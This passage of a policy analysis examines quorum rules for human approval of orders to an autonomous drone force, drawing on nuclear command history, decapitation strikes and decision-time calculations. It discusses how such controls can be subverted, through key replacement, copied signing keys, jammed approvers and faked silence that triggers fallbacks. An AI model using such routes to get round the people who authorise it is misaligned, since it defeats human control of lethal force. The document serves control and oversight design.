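The government would also need a way to install a new algorithm on drones already in service. That update system needs as much protection as the orders themselves, because anyone who can replace the public keys on a drone can name themselves as all five approvers.

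### Quorums that never make the news

None of this gives a failure rate. Fortune reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs counted a record 207 attacks on cryptocurrency systems in the first half of 2026. Losses were about $972 million, less than half the amount stolen in the first half of 2025. DeepStrike's *Biggest Crypto Hacks of All Time* attributes most of the 2026 total to two thefts. The count includes many systems without a threshold and leaves out every quorum that worked without incident, so a designer can't use it to estimate how likely a 3-of-5 rule is to fail.

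The mix of reported cases is probably misleading as well. Lost keys may be more common, relative to stolen ones, than news coverage indicates. Anyone can see a theft from a public blockchain, and a cancelled election is hard to hide, but a company that locks itself out of its own archive may not tell anyone.

ICANN's ceremonies are an exception, because ICANN broadcasts them even when nothing goes wrong. The broken safe delayed the fortieth ceremony. But ICANN schedules its ceremonies well in advance, so its record is poor evidence of whether three officials would answer an urgent call in the middle of the night.

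These cases provide the least evidence about armed attack. Nobody killed a key holder or jammed the network to prevent an approval. The thieves needed the systems to keep working, at least until they had moved the money. The pandemic came closest to a wartime emergency, but it only stopped ICANN's officers from travelling. They could still send their keys by post, and they had weeks to do so.

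## Nuclear command as a record of the same trade-off

Since 1945, governments have wanted nuclear weapons that always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. "Always" corresponds to liveness and "never" to safety.

The correspondence is inexact in two ways. First, Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* divides failures of "never" into accidents and unauthorised use, and a quorum helps only with the second. It would not stop a badly designed warhead from detonating in a fire. Second, the United States treats an order as proper if it comes from the president, so a launch on a president's whim would satisfy "never". Safety for a command quorum is stricter, because it requires the approval to be legitimate. The nuclear record therefore offers more evidence on how to stop subordinates and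 thieves than on how to stop a leader.

The main threat to "always" is a decapitation strike. A state that fears one can keep its warheads assembled and ready, but this leaves fewer barriers to misuse. Taking them apart limits what a rogue officer can do, but it also limits how a loyal officer can respond to an attack.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver distinguishes two ways of settling the dilemma. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the decision to fire and much of the physical control of the weapons. Under delegative control, commanders in the field hold the weapons and can decide to fire them.

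Arceneaux objects that soldiers must fire the weapons, so every state hands over the ability to fire at some point, and it is more useful to ask when. Delegative states hand it over in peacetime and assertive states late in a crisis. Conditional states, a category Arceneaux adds, keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, then assemble them and pass them to commanders early in a crisis. The classification is based on the ability to fire, so an officer with a working, unlocked weapon counts as having control even if the rules forbid firing.

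Arceneaux's theory of how states choose a nuclear command system starts with whether the country has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces and whether the regime faces threats at home, such as a coup or a rebellion.

| Stronger enemy nearby | Threat to the regime at home | Predicted control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative | Accident or unauthorised use |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional | Unintended escalation |
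| No | Yes | Assertive | Decapitation |
| No | No | Depends on how independent the military is | Varies |

Leaders who face a strong enemy have reason to delegate control of nuclear weapons, because the threat of early nuclear use deters an invasion they could not otherwise stop. France did this in the Cold War when it gave its First Army the ability to use tactical nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance. Leaders who fear a coup have reason not to delegate, since they do not want to arm their rivals. If neither threat is present, the armed forces, which prefer delegation, get it to the extent that they run their own affairs.

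Arceneaux tests the theory on India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Three countries are too few to firmly test a theory with three variables, and states hide their launch procedures, so the table is more persuasive as an account of incentives than as a general rule.

The country with the drones fears both an invasion and a coup, so the theory predicts conditional control. For a quorum, that might mean a threshold of four approvals in peacetime and two in a crisis. Arceneaux's objections to conditional control would apply to this arrangement. An enemy may see the looser control as preparation for an attack and strike first, and political leaders lose control of the armed forces when everyone is most likely to misread events.

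Assertive control does not require a high threshold. A ruler who fears the generals may want to be the only person who can give the order, which is assertive control with a threshold of one. Russia may combine central control with a higher threshold. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, classes Russia and North Korea as conditional and China as assertive, and describes a Russian procedure in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must act together. If all three must consent, this is a 3-of-3 quorum and any one of them can block a launch. But the president appoints the other two, and it is unclear from outside whether they can refuse or only pass the order on.

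### The American chain

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds the war plans and the means to communicate. The president may consult advisers, such as the defence secretary and the head of Strategic Command, but does not need their agreement. After choosing an option, the president reads a code from a card to prove their identity to the Pentagon's command centre.

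Officers turn a launch decision into a short coded message and send it to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. In an underground missile centre, two officers compare the codes in the message with sealed codes from a safe that neither can open alone. If the codes match, the crew enters the unlock code from the message and both officers turn their keys, which casts one of the two votes needed to fire. Similar two-person rules apply to maintenance, so nobody is ever alone with a nuclear weapon.

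The threshold is thus one person at the top and at least four at the bottom, even though the president makes the only real judgment in the chain and the crews only check whether two codes match. Because the crews' question is factual, any two honest officers will give the same answer within seconds, so the second one stops a traitor and almost never blocks a proper order. Two honest leaders deciding whether to start a nuclear war may well disagree, so requiring both to agree could block a proper order. The arrangement also reflects President Truman's decision, after the bombing of Nagasaki, to take the choice to use nuclear weapons away from the generals. Later safeguards were mostly meant to keep that choice from returning to them.

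Defenders of sole authority argue first that it is fast, since a president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide. They also argue that it lets voters and historians know whom to hold responsible. Finally, they argue that it helps deterrence, because an enemy who knew that retaliation required several people's consent might hope to kill or frighten enough of them to block it, or to jam their communications.

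The deterrence argument depends on the line of succession, because with only one approver the blocking group is also one. If the president dies, authority passes to the vice-president and then down a list, so an enemy has to eliminate or isolate everyone on it. A president who is alive and refuses, however, blocks the launch completely. Succession therefore treats a dead approver differently from an unwilling one, which a plain m-of-n rule cannot do.

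It also depends on knowing who is in charge. When a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, Reagan was in surgery, the vice-president was on an aeroplane, and the FBI had taken the president's code card along with his clothes. Nobody formally transferred his powers. (Predelegation and automatic retaliation are attempts to deal with worse cases.)

The case against sole authority is that nobody below the president is responsible for checking whether a launch order is sane. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but this duty is a weak check on an order that looks lawful. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said he would have told a president that he was not ready to proceed with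 an order he thought illegal, but that he didn't know exactly what would happen next.

Officials have sometimes improvised a quorum. James Schlesinger, defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last weeks in office, later said that he had told commanders to check with him about unusual orders from the White House. Such an arrangement might stop a disaster, but it has no legal basis, and an officer who followed it could be disobeying a valid order.

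The speed argument applies only in some cases. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first, with no missiles on the way, usually has time for a second opinion. Several proposals would require another official's consent only in that case.

### The coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon or its launch system. Someone who possesses the weapon cannot arm or launch it without the right code, and later versions of the lock shut themselves down after too many wrong attempts.

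In late 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. The discovery led to President Kennedy's order in June 1962 to put locks on American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

Many officers disliked the idea. They worried that a lock could jam, that entering a code would take time, and that the code might never arrive. The last worry was the most serious, because a force of 1,000 missiles loses about ten if one lock in a hundred jams, but all 1,000 if an attack destroys the headquarters that sends the code. The American navy made a similar argument about its missile submarines, which are hard to reach under water. Until 1997, their crews could launch without a code from outside, though several people had to cooperate. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain's air force armed its last nuclear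 bombs, which it retired in 1998, with a key like one for a bicycle lock.

Blair's account of the all-zero Minuteman code, the best-known story about the locks, is disputed. He said that Strategic Air Command chose the zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair was a witness, but he gave his account about thirty years after the events, and the Air Force has a reputation to protect. No public document seems to settle the dispute.

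The story is useful to quorum designers even if it is only possibly true, because whoever operates a lock and will be blamed if a legitimate order fails has a reason to weaken the lock quietly. If the drone force set up all five officials' signing devices and kept copies of the keys "for emergencies", the effective threshold would be one, whatever number the law required. An outside inspector would have to test the real system, because the flaw would not appear in the written rules.

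### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The American crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. It had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew were short of air and suffering in the heat.

According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, then helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. In the popular version, firing normally required the consent of the captain and the political officer (2-of-2), but on B-59 it also required Arkhipov's (3-of-3) because he happened to be travelling with them, and he refused.

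Much of this is uncertain. The story of the order depends heavily on Orlov's account, which some other veterans of the mission doubted. Accounts also differ on whether the three-man rule existed and whether firing required permission from Moscow. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns. He feared a captain in that position could have dived at once and concluded that he was under attack.

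If Orlov's version is right, the number of officers may have mattered less than their being together in person. Savitsky seems to have changed his mind because of what his colleagues said, before anyone needed to cast a formal veto. Five officials who each tap "approve" on a separate device would lose that chance to argue. A rule could require them to join a call before signing, but this would take time and rely on one more network that an enemy can jam.

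### The Biden–Xi understanding

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser called the affirmation the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

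The published sentence doesn't define human control, provide for inspections or specify how many humans must be involved, so one president acting alone would satisfy it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still credits the sentence with easing fears that major powers would automate launch decisions, and with showing that they could agree on the subject at all.

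Attempts to extend the principle to other states have been less successful. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, and China abstained. Opposing the resolution doesn't necessarily mean supporting automated launch. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to a global regime controlling the technology. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators dropped language on AI in nuclear command from the draft, according to InDepthNews, and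 the conference ended without a consensus document.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement, but Trump and Xi do not seem to have renewed it in any published text. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In the declaration they issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

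A day later, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Moving several thousand drones to another coast would probably count as a major action, but each shot they fire there might not.

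### How far the comparison reaches

Nuclear command shows that a military can accept locks enforced by software or hardware, even on its most important weapons. It also shows where to expect resistance, and that states facing different threats will want different rules. It is much weaker evidence of how well the rules work. There has been no publicly known unauthorised nuclear launch in about eighty years, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, that record is compatible with a true risk of almost 4 percent a year. The evidence on liveness is even weaker, because no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so only exercises have tested the modern chain of command.

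A nuclear order is also a rare, separate event, usually chosen from a short list of prepared plans, while an AI force receives orders all day for many purposes. Suppose the drones need 200 orders a day and an official takes five minutes to read each one. Under the 3-of-5 rule, each official would spend ten hours a day approving orders, even if the five shared the work equally, and they would soon start signing without reading. A quorum could realistically cover only a few kinds of order, such as a change of objective or a move into the capital, and someone would have to decide which kinds to include, a step that a nuclear launch doesn't require.

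The default action also differs. A nuclear missile that receives no valid order stays in its silo, which is the right outcome on nearly every day. Drones already in the air have no equally harmless default.

A nuclear order passes through officers who might refuse it if it were plainly mad, even though their job is only to check codes. Autonomous drones lack that safeguard, so letting one person authorize their use, as the United States does with nuclear weapons, would be riskier.

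## Fallbacks for when the approvers are killed or cut off

No threshold helps if one strike kills all five approvers. Governments preparing for nuclear war have faced the same problem since the 1950s and have used four kinds of fallback. Succession passes a dead leader's office to a named deputy. Predelegation authorizes subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions. A leader can also leave sealed instructions for an officer to open later, or arrange for retaliation to follow more or less automatically.

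| Fallback | Main case | Who acts once the leaders are gone | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | United States | The next official on a legal list | One |
| Predelegation | American commanders from the 1950s to the 1970s | Any authorized commander | One, with up to seven people to choose from |
| Sealed instructions | British missile submarines | The captain and crew | The number of crew needed to fire |
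| Automatic or semi-automatic retaliation | Soviet Union, North Korea | Duty officers or missile units following a plan | However few people can create or fake the trigger |

### Succession

The American line of presidential succession runs from the vice-president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, in the order Congress created the departments. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers doubt that this would work in a nuclear war. An attack could kill or isolate most of the people in the line within minutes, and war plans are so secret and complex that few survivors would be ready to use them.

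The United States has tried to make it harder to kill everyone in the presidential line of succession. One cabinet member stays away when the rest of the government gathers for the State of the Union address. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force always kept a command plane in the air with a general on board. In the 1980s, according to the journalist James Mann, the Reagan administration rehearsed sending three teams out of Washington, each with a cabinet member prepared to become president. In some circumstances, the plan would have set aside the legal order of succession.

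Another option is devolution, in which military command passes from the president to the defence secretary and then down the ranks. Feaver and Geers warn that this could produce "multiple presidents" if a lost official regains contact after someone else has taken over. A quorum would face the agreement problem again, because the old approvers and their replacements could each issue a valid order. Numbering each transfer of authority would let drones ignore the older group, but only if they had been notified of the transfer.

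### Predelegation

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to reach him or a successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly declassified set of instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, permitted retaliation for an attack on the United States only if communication had become impossible and procedures approved by the president had confirmed that a nuclear attack had occurred. The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor.

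Eisenhower tightened the wording himself. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that he also did not want those commanders to pass the authority further down without his approval.

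The terms were still broad. Burr notes that they covered a major assault on American forces abroad, even a non-nuclear one. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American units in West Germany with ordinary tanks and guns, the European commander could have replied with nuclear weapons.

Predelegation also limits the use of locks. Feaver and Geers explain that it is meant for cases in which all contact with political leaders is lost, so the commander must already have everything needed to give a valid order. Any of the commanders could therefore have given an unauthorized order that looked authorized to the crews below. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The instructions to his command required an attack to have happened first.

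Up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, and it is not publicly known whether any remains.

### Sealed letters

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen for nuclear decisions. The commonly reported options are to retaliate, hold fire, put the submarine under an ally's command, or let the captain decide. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so nobody has published one.

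The letter records what the prime minister wanted, but the captain has to judge from underwater whether the government is really gone. According to a widely repeated story that officials have not confirmed, the crew checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

Arceneaux reports that Britain turned down American coded locks and trusted its forces not to fire without political approval. Enough of the crew acting together could therefore fire without the letter, so the letter doesn't lower the effective threshold.

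### Perimeter and North Korea's law

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their account, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with the General Staff and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the officers could launch rockets that would radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

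According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. The popular story that a computer can launch a nuclear strike by itself is a rumour. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot check how it works today.

Under a North Korean law of September 2022, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands the nuclear forces. How this would work in practice is not public. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) argues that people would still be involved, since the law also creates a body of appointees to assist Kim Jong Un from decision to execution. The article's best guess is an order written beforehand and sent to missile units, with no successor reviewing it. Such a plan lets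 Kim avoid naming an heir, who could become a rival.

The trigger is the weak point because an attack need only put the command system "in danger" to meet it. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, notes that American air campaigns usually begin with strikes on communications and leaders. Some countries use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attacker with no nuclear aims could set off the response. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* likewise predicts that the clause will make nuclear use by accident or miscalculation more likely.

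In 2026 North Korea added a different fallback. Article 89 of its revised constitution allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the country's first mention of delegation. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the clause probably just publicises older plans, and the 2022 law also provided for delegation, although the site's earlier article had found nothing in that law about passing authority to a successor. North Korea itself posted the constitution online in November, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026), so it presumably wants other countries to read the clause.

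### Strikes on leaders since 2024

Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, on 27 September 2024, and killed his expected successor within a week. Hezbollah did not name a new leader until late October. It kept firing throughout, launching about 250 rockets and other projectiles on one day in November, and accepted a ceasefire later that month.

In June 2025 Israel opened a war with Iran by killing senior commanders. New Lines Magazine reports that many of them were asleep at home. Iran named replacements the same day. Four days later Israel said it had killed one of them, Ali Shadmani, the new head of the central wartime headquarters.

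The largest test came on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian state television, cited by DW, said the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards died at a meeting of the Defence Council. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that planners had changed the timing at the last minute because of intelligence about a meeting.

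The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026) describes a strategy, developed over 20 years, that lets Iran's junior commanders fight on under "general instructions" if the leadership is lost. Khamenei had also reportedly picked Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, as a de facto deputy to command the armed forces if the United States attacked, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). A day after the strike, Iran was still firing missiles at a growing list of targets in Israel and the Gulf, Fortune (2026) reported.

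The American military said the first day's retaliation caused it no casualties and no meaningful damage. That is weak evidence about Iran's command, because the attackers were also bombing Iran's missiles and had an interest in describing the retaliation as feeble.

It was less clear who could give new orders. Three weeks later, Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, had not appeared in public. Israel's prime minister said he wasn't sure who was running Iran, a remark that also served Israel's purposes (1News, 2026). By the end of March, an Israeli official had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the new leader made decisions "from time to time" and was largely isolated for his protection. Mojtaba had reportedly approved Ghalibaf's part in preliminary talks with the United States.

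These cases suggest that forces with prior authority can keep shooting after their leaders die. They are less encouraging about new decisions, such as changing the objective or agreeing to stop, which are the ones governments would most want a quorum to make.

### An hour of silence

Suppose the drones need four approvals out of five, and full authority passes to one deputy after an hour without a quorum. This rule has the same flaw as the defence minister's ten-minute fallback but is easier to exploit, because the deputy only has to block or hide two officials' replies. The deputy could do this by jamming two telephones or tampering with the server that records replies. For anyone able to do either, the effective threshold drops from four to one.

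A patient deputy could gain authority by waiting for the quorum to fail. If each official has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, the quorum fails on 8.1 percent of requests. Over ten requests, there is a 57 percent chance that authority passes to the deputy at least once without any sabotage.

The table compares this fallback with alternatives. It uses the earlier illustrative figures, a 5 percent chance of corruption and a 10 percent chance of absence, for both officials and deputies. It also assumes independent faults, one urgent request per term, and plotters who can always produce the silence they need.

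| Fallback for a 4-of-5 quorum | Wrongful order possible | Rightful order blocked | Highest cost ratio at which the fallback is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003 | 0.081 | – |
| One deputy | 0.050 | 0.008 | 1.5 |
| Two of three deputies | 0.007 | 0.002 | 11 |
| Three of five deputies | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 70 |
| One deputy per official, still four of five | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 210 |

Letting one deputy replace the approvers is justified only if a wrongful order is less than about one and a half times as harmful as a blocked one. Requiring a fourth approval is justified only if a wrongful order is at least 65 times as harmful. A government with good reason to require four approvals therefore can't justify letting one deputy replace them.

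The last row uses the same five deputies as the row above it, but each inherits only one official's vote. Plotters still need four votes, so the risk of a wrongful order falls by almost two-thirds. The drawback is that if a strike kills all five officials, four of the five deputies must answer. That fails 8 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for a panel that needs only three.

### Making the fallback harder to abuse

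The rule should require more evidence than a loss of contact. Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter both required evidence of a nuclear attack as well. The drones' software could require signs of an attack from sensors that neither the deputies nor the approvers control. This would stop a deputy from taking over just by jamming the approvers' communications, but it would also stop the deputies from taking over if an enemy poisoned or arrested the approvers instead of launching missiles.

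A refusal should never start the countdown to a transfer of power, because an official who answers "no" is not missing. The rule could also let any living approver cancel the transfer to the deputies with one signed message. That would defeat a faked silence as long as one honest approver had a working link, but it would also let one corrupt survivor block the deputies from taking over.

Someone would have to inspect these fallbacks in the field. In 1961 the American military assured the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that its nuclear forces were safe and secure. McNamara sent an assistant to check. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) reports that the assistant found widespread violations of the two-man rule and badly implemented locks.

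A deputy doesn't need every power the quorum had. President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* describes a 1957 draft of Eisenhower's authorization that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* includes an instruction to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

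Some later plans were less careful. Feaver and Geers describe a plan, still in force in 1968, that in some circumstances provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons, which must work within a short time and whose misuse may do less harm. Deputies might be allowed to move the drones to either coast and attack ships at sea, but not to send them inland. Surrounding parliament with drones would then still require four approvals, even if someone faked the approvers' silence.

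The approvers could go further and sign a sealed order themselves. If four of the five had already approved an order to defend whichever coast a fleet approaches, a plotter who faked the approvers' silence could trigger only that order. But like any stockpile of signed orders, this covers only situations the approvers foresaw.

Letting the surviving approvers appoint replacements is dangerous if plotters can control who survives or appears to survive. Requiring a full quorum for each appointment is safer but fails once too many members have died. The full quorum can avoid both problems by approving a list of replacements in peacetime. Shadmani's death suggests that the list needs several names for each seat, and that some names should be kept secret from the enemy, with the drones still able to recognise those people's keys.

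The replacements must live and work far from the people they would replace. 38 North's 2022 article says a successor to Kim would likewise need a separate command centre. Approvers should also avoid meeting in person during a war, even though officers together aboard B-59 may have talked their captain out of disaster.

A longer wait before authority passes to deputies gives people more time to discover that someone has faked the approvers' silence. A missile submarine can wait for days because it is hard to find, but drones facing an invasion fleet cannot wait that long. Press notes that an attacker may need only to delay the victim's command system while other weapons arrive. A compromise would give deputies narrow defensive powers within minutes and wider powers after a day.

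### Whether a fallback deters the strike

The main argument for predelegation is that an enemy gains less from killing leaders whose forces will fight on anyway. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the 2022 clause as a warning to this effect to South Korea and the United States, which have rehearsed strikes to kill North Korea's leaders. The warning became more urgent after the attack on Iran. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea quoted by The News, called Iran "the wake-up call".

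A fallback can deter only enemies who know about it. Eisenhower's instructions stayed out of public view until the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich defended Perimeter on other grounds, arguing that leaders who trusted it could wait out an uncertain warning instead of firing at once.

Iran's mosaic defence was publicly known, but it did not prevent the strike of February 2026. This weakens the deterrence argument only somewhat, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and its enemies may have judged that they could bear the retaliation, and because nobody can count any strikes that fallbacks did prevent.

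The case against dispersing the ability to launch weapons is that more people can then start a war. Arceneaux notes that a commander about to be overrun might fire without asking. But Press points out that a country must disperse the ability to launch its weapons as well as the weapons themselves, or a strike on its leaders would still disarm it.

No American commander is known to have misused predelegated authority in the roughly two decades it lasted. By the rule of thumb used earlier for launches, that record is compatible with a risk of about 15 percent a year. We can also infer little from it about wartime, because the conditions in the instructions never arose.

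For a quorum over AI, I would put less weight on deterrence than a nuclear planner does.

 

Publishing the terms of a fallback would help deter an invader, but it would also show a plotter at home which conditions to fake. Feaver and Geers describe a similar problem in deciding how much to reveal about nuclear predelegation. A government could announce that deputies exist and what they may do, while keeping their names and the checks on the trigger secret.

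Standing orders could also delegate the approvers' authority to the AI system itself. Under Oktenli's rule, by contrast, a machine aborts a high-stakes action if authorization doesn't arrive in time. If the approvers were killed, the drones could still watch the southern coast but couldn't fire on the fleet unless human deputies took over in time.

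## Measured decision times in missile and drone defence

How long a quorum or its deputies have to act depends on the incoming weapon. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives 30 minutes for a missile from the far side of the planet and 15 for one from a submarine near the coast. Blair estimates that American land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of an order, so a decision to fire back before the warheads land must be made no later than about five minutes before impact.

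For the other weapons in the table, the decision is whether to shoot them down. Published decision times for these weapons are scarce, so the figures are calculated from speed and distance. The calculations ignore air resistance and allow 20 seconds for an interceptor to launch and reach its target.

| Incoming weapon | Detection to impact | Latest useful decision after detection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
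| Intercontinental missile | 30 min | 25 min | Blair |
| Submarine-launched missile | 15 min | 10 min | Blair |
| Hypersonic glider | 5 min 50 s | 5 min 30 s | Calculated: 2 km per second, seen at 700 km |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 4 min 5 s | 3 min 45 s | Calculated: 300 km range, seen at launch |
| Small drone | 100 s | 80 s | Calculated: 30 m per second, seen at 3 km |
| Sea-skimming missile, subsonic | 90 s | 70 s | Calculated: 300 m per second, seen at 28 km |
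| Rocket | 65 s | 45 s | Calculated: 20 km range, seen at launch |
| Sea-skimming missile, supersonic | 30 s | 10 s | Calculated: 900 m per second, seen at 28 km |

The calculated times are close to the best case. A hypersonic glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radar detects it later. It can also turn. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) warn that such weapons may shorten the time for a response because American sensors struggle to track them.

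### Where the half hour goes

A leader gets only part of the 25 minutes to decide. The next table divides up the flight time of an intercontinental missile, using figures from Blair and three other sources. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) estimates when satellites and radar would both have confirmed an attack. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) covers the check on whether the warning is genuine. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) gives a longer time than Blair for sending the order and launching.

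| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by two kinds of sensor | 5 to 10 min | Podvig |
| Assessment of the warning | 3 to 4 min | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Conference, counting only the briefing | as little as 30 s | Blair |
| Decision | 6 min or less | Blair |
| Transmission and launch | under 5 min, or 5 to 10 | Blair; Ford |

If the decision takes the full six minutes, the steps take about 20 to 30 minutes in total. At 30 minutes, there is no time to gather the people who are supposed to confer. Russia has even less time because its two kinds of sensor might not both confirm an attack until 10 to 17 minutes before impact.

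Estimates of how long a president would have to decide whether to retaliate vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three minutes at best, Ford gives perhaps ten, and an issue brief from the nuclear-security organisation NTI gives at most twelve. None of these is a measurement of a real decision to retaliate.

Blair reports that missile launches by North Korea and other countries triggered emergency conferences in the decade before 2018, and that the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined. Under the American system the president could still have acted alone, but a quorum of those advisers would have failed.

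### What a quorum adds

Suppose each of n approvers replies independently after a random time that averages μ seconds. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that someone who has not replied yet is as likely to reply in the next second as in any other. The average wait for the mth approval is then

μ × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1)].

If five approvers each take 60 seconds on average to reply, the first reply arrives after an average of 60/5 = 12 seconds. Four people are then left, so the second takes another 60/4 = 15 seconds. The remaining gaps are 20, 30 and 60 seconds. The third approval therefore arrives after 47 seconds on average, the fourth after 77 and the fifth after 137.

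| Rule | Average wait | Ready in 45 s (rocket) | Ready in 80 s (small drone) | Ready in 3 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named official | 60 s | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| 3-of-5 | 47 s | 55% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 77 s | 22% | 60% | 98% |
| 5-of-5 | 137 s | 4% | 22% | 77% |

A 3-of-5 quorum is faster on average than one named official, because it uses whichever three replies come first. It loses that advantage when officials die. The average wait is 65 seconds with one official dead and rises to 110 seconds with two dead, because all three survivors must then reply. Asking three named officials one after another would take 180 seconds.

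The average reply time is a poor guide to whether a quorum will meet a deadline. Suppose each official answers after 20 seconds four times out of five and after 220 seconds the other time, for an average of 60 seconds. With a two-minute deadline, the 3-of-5 rule fails 6 percent of the time, 4-of-5 fails 26 percent and 5-of-5 fails 67 percent. If every official always took 60 seconds, none of these rules would fail. The higher the threshold, the more likely the quorum is to need an official who replies late. A government that tests its approvers should therefore record how often they are very late.

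The exponential model is optimistic because it includes approvals made before anyone could have read the order. Adding 30 seconds of reading time cuts the chance of getting 3 of 5 approvals before the rocket arrives from 55 to 8 percent. The model also assumes that delays are independent, although one failed alarm system could delay all five officials.

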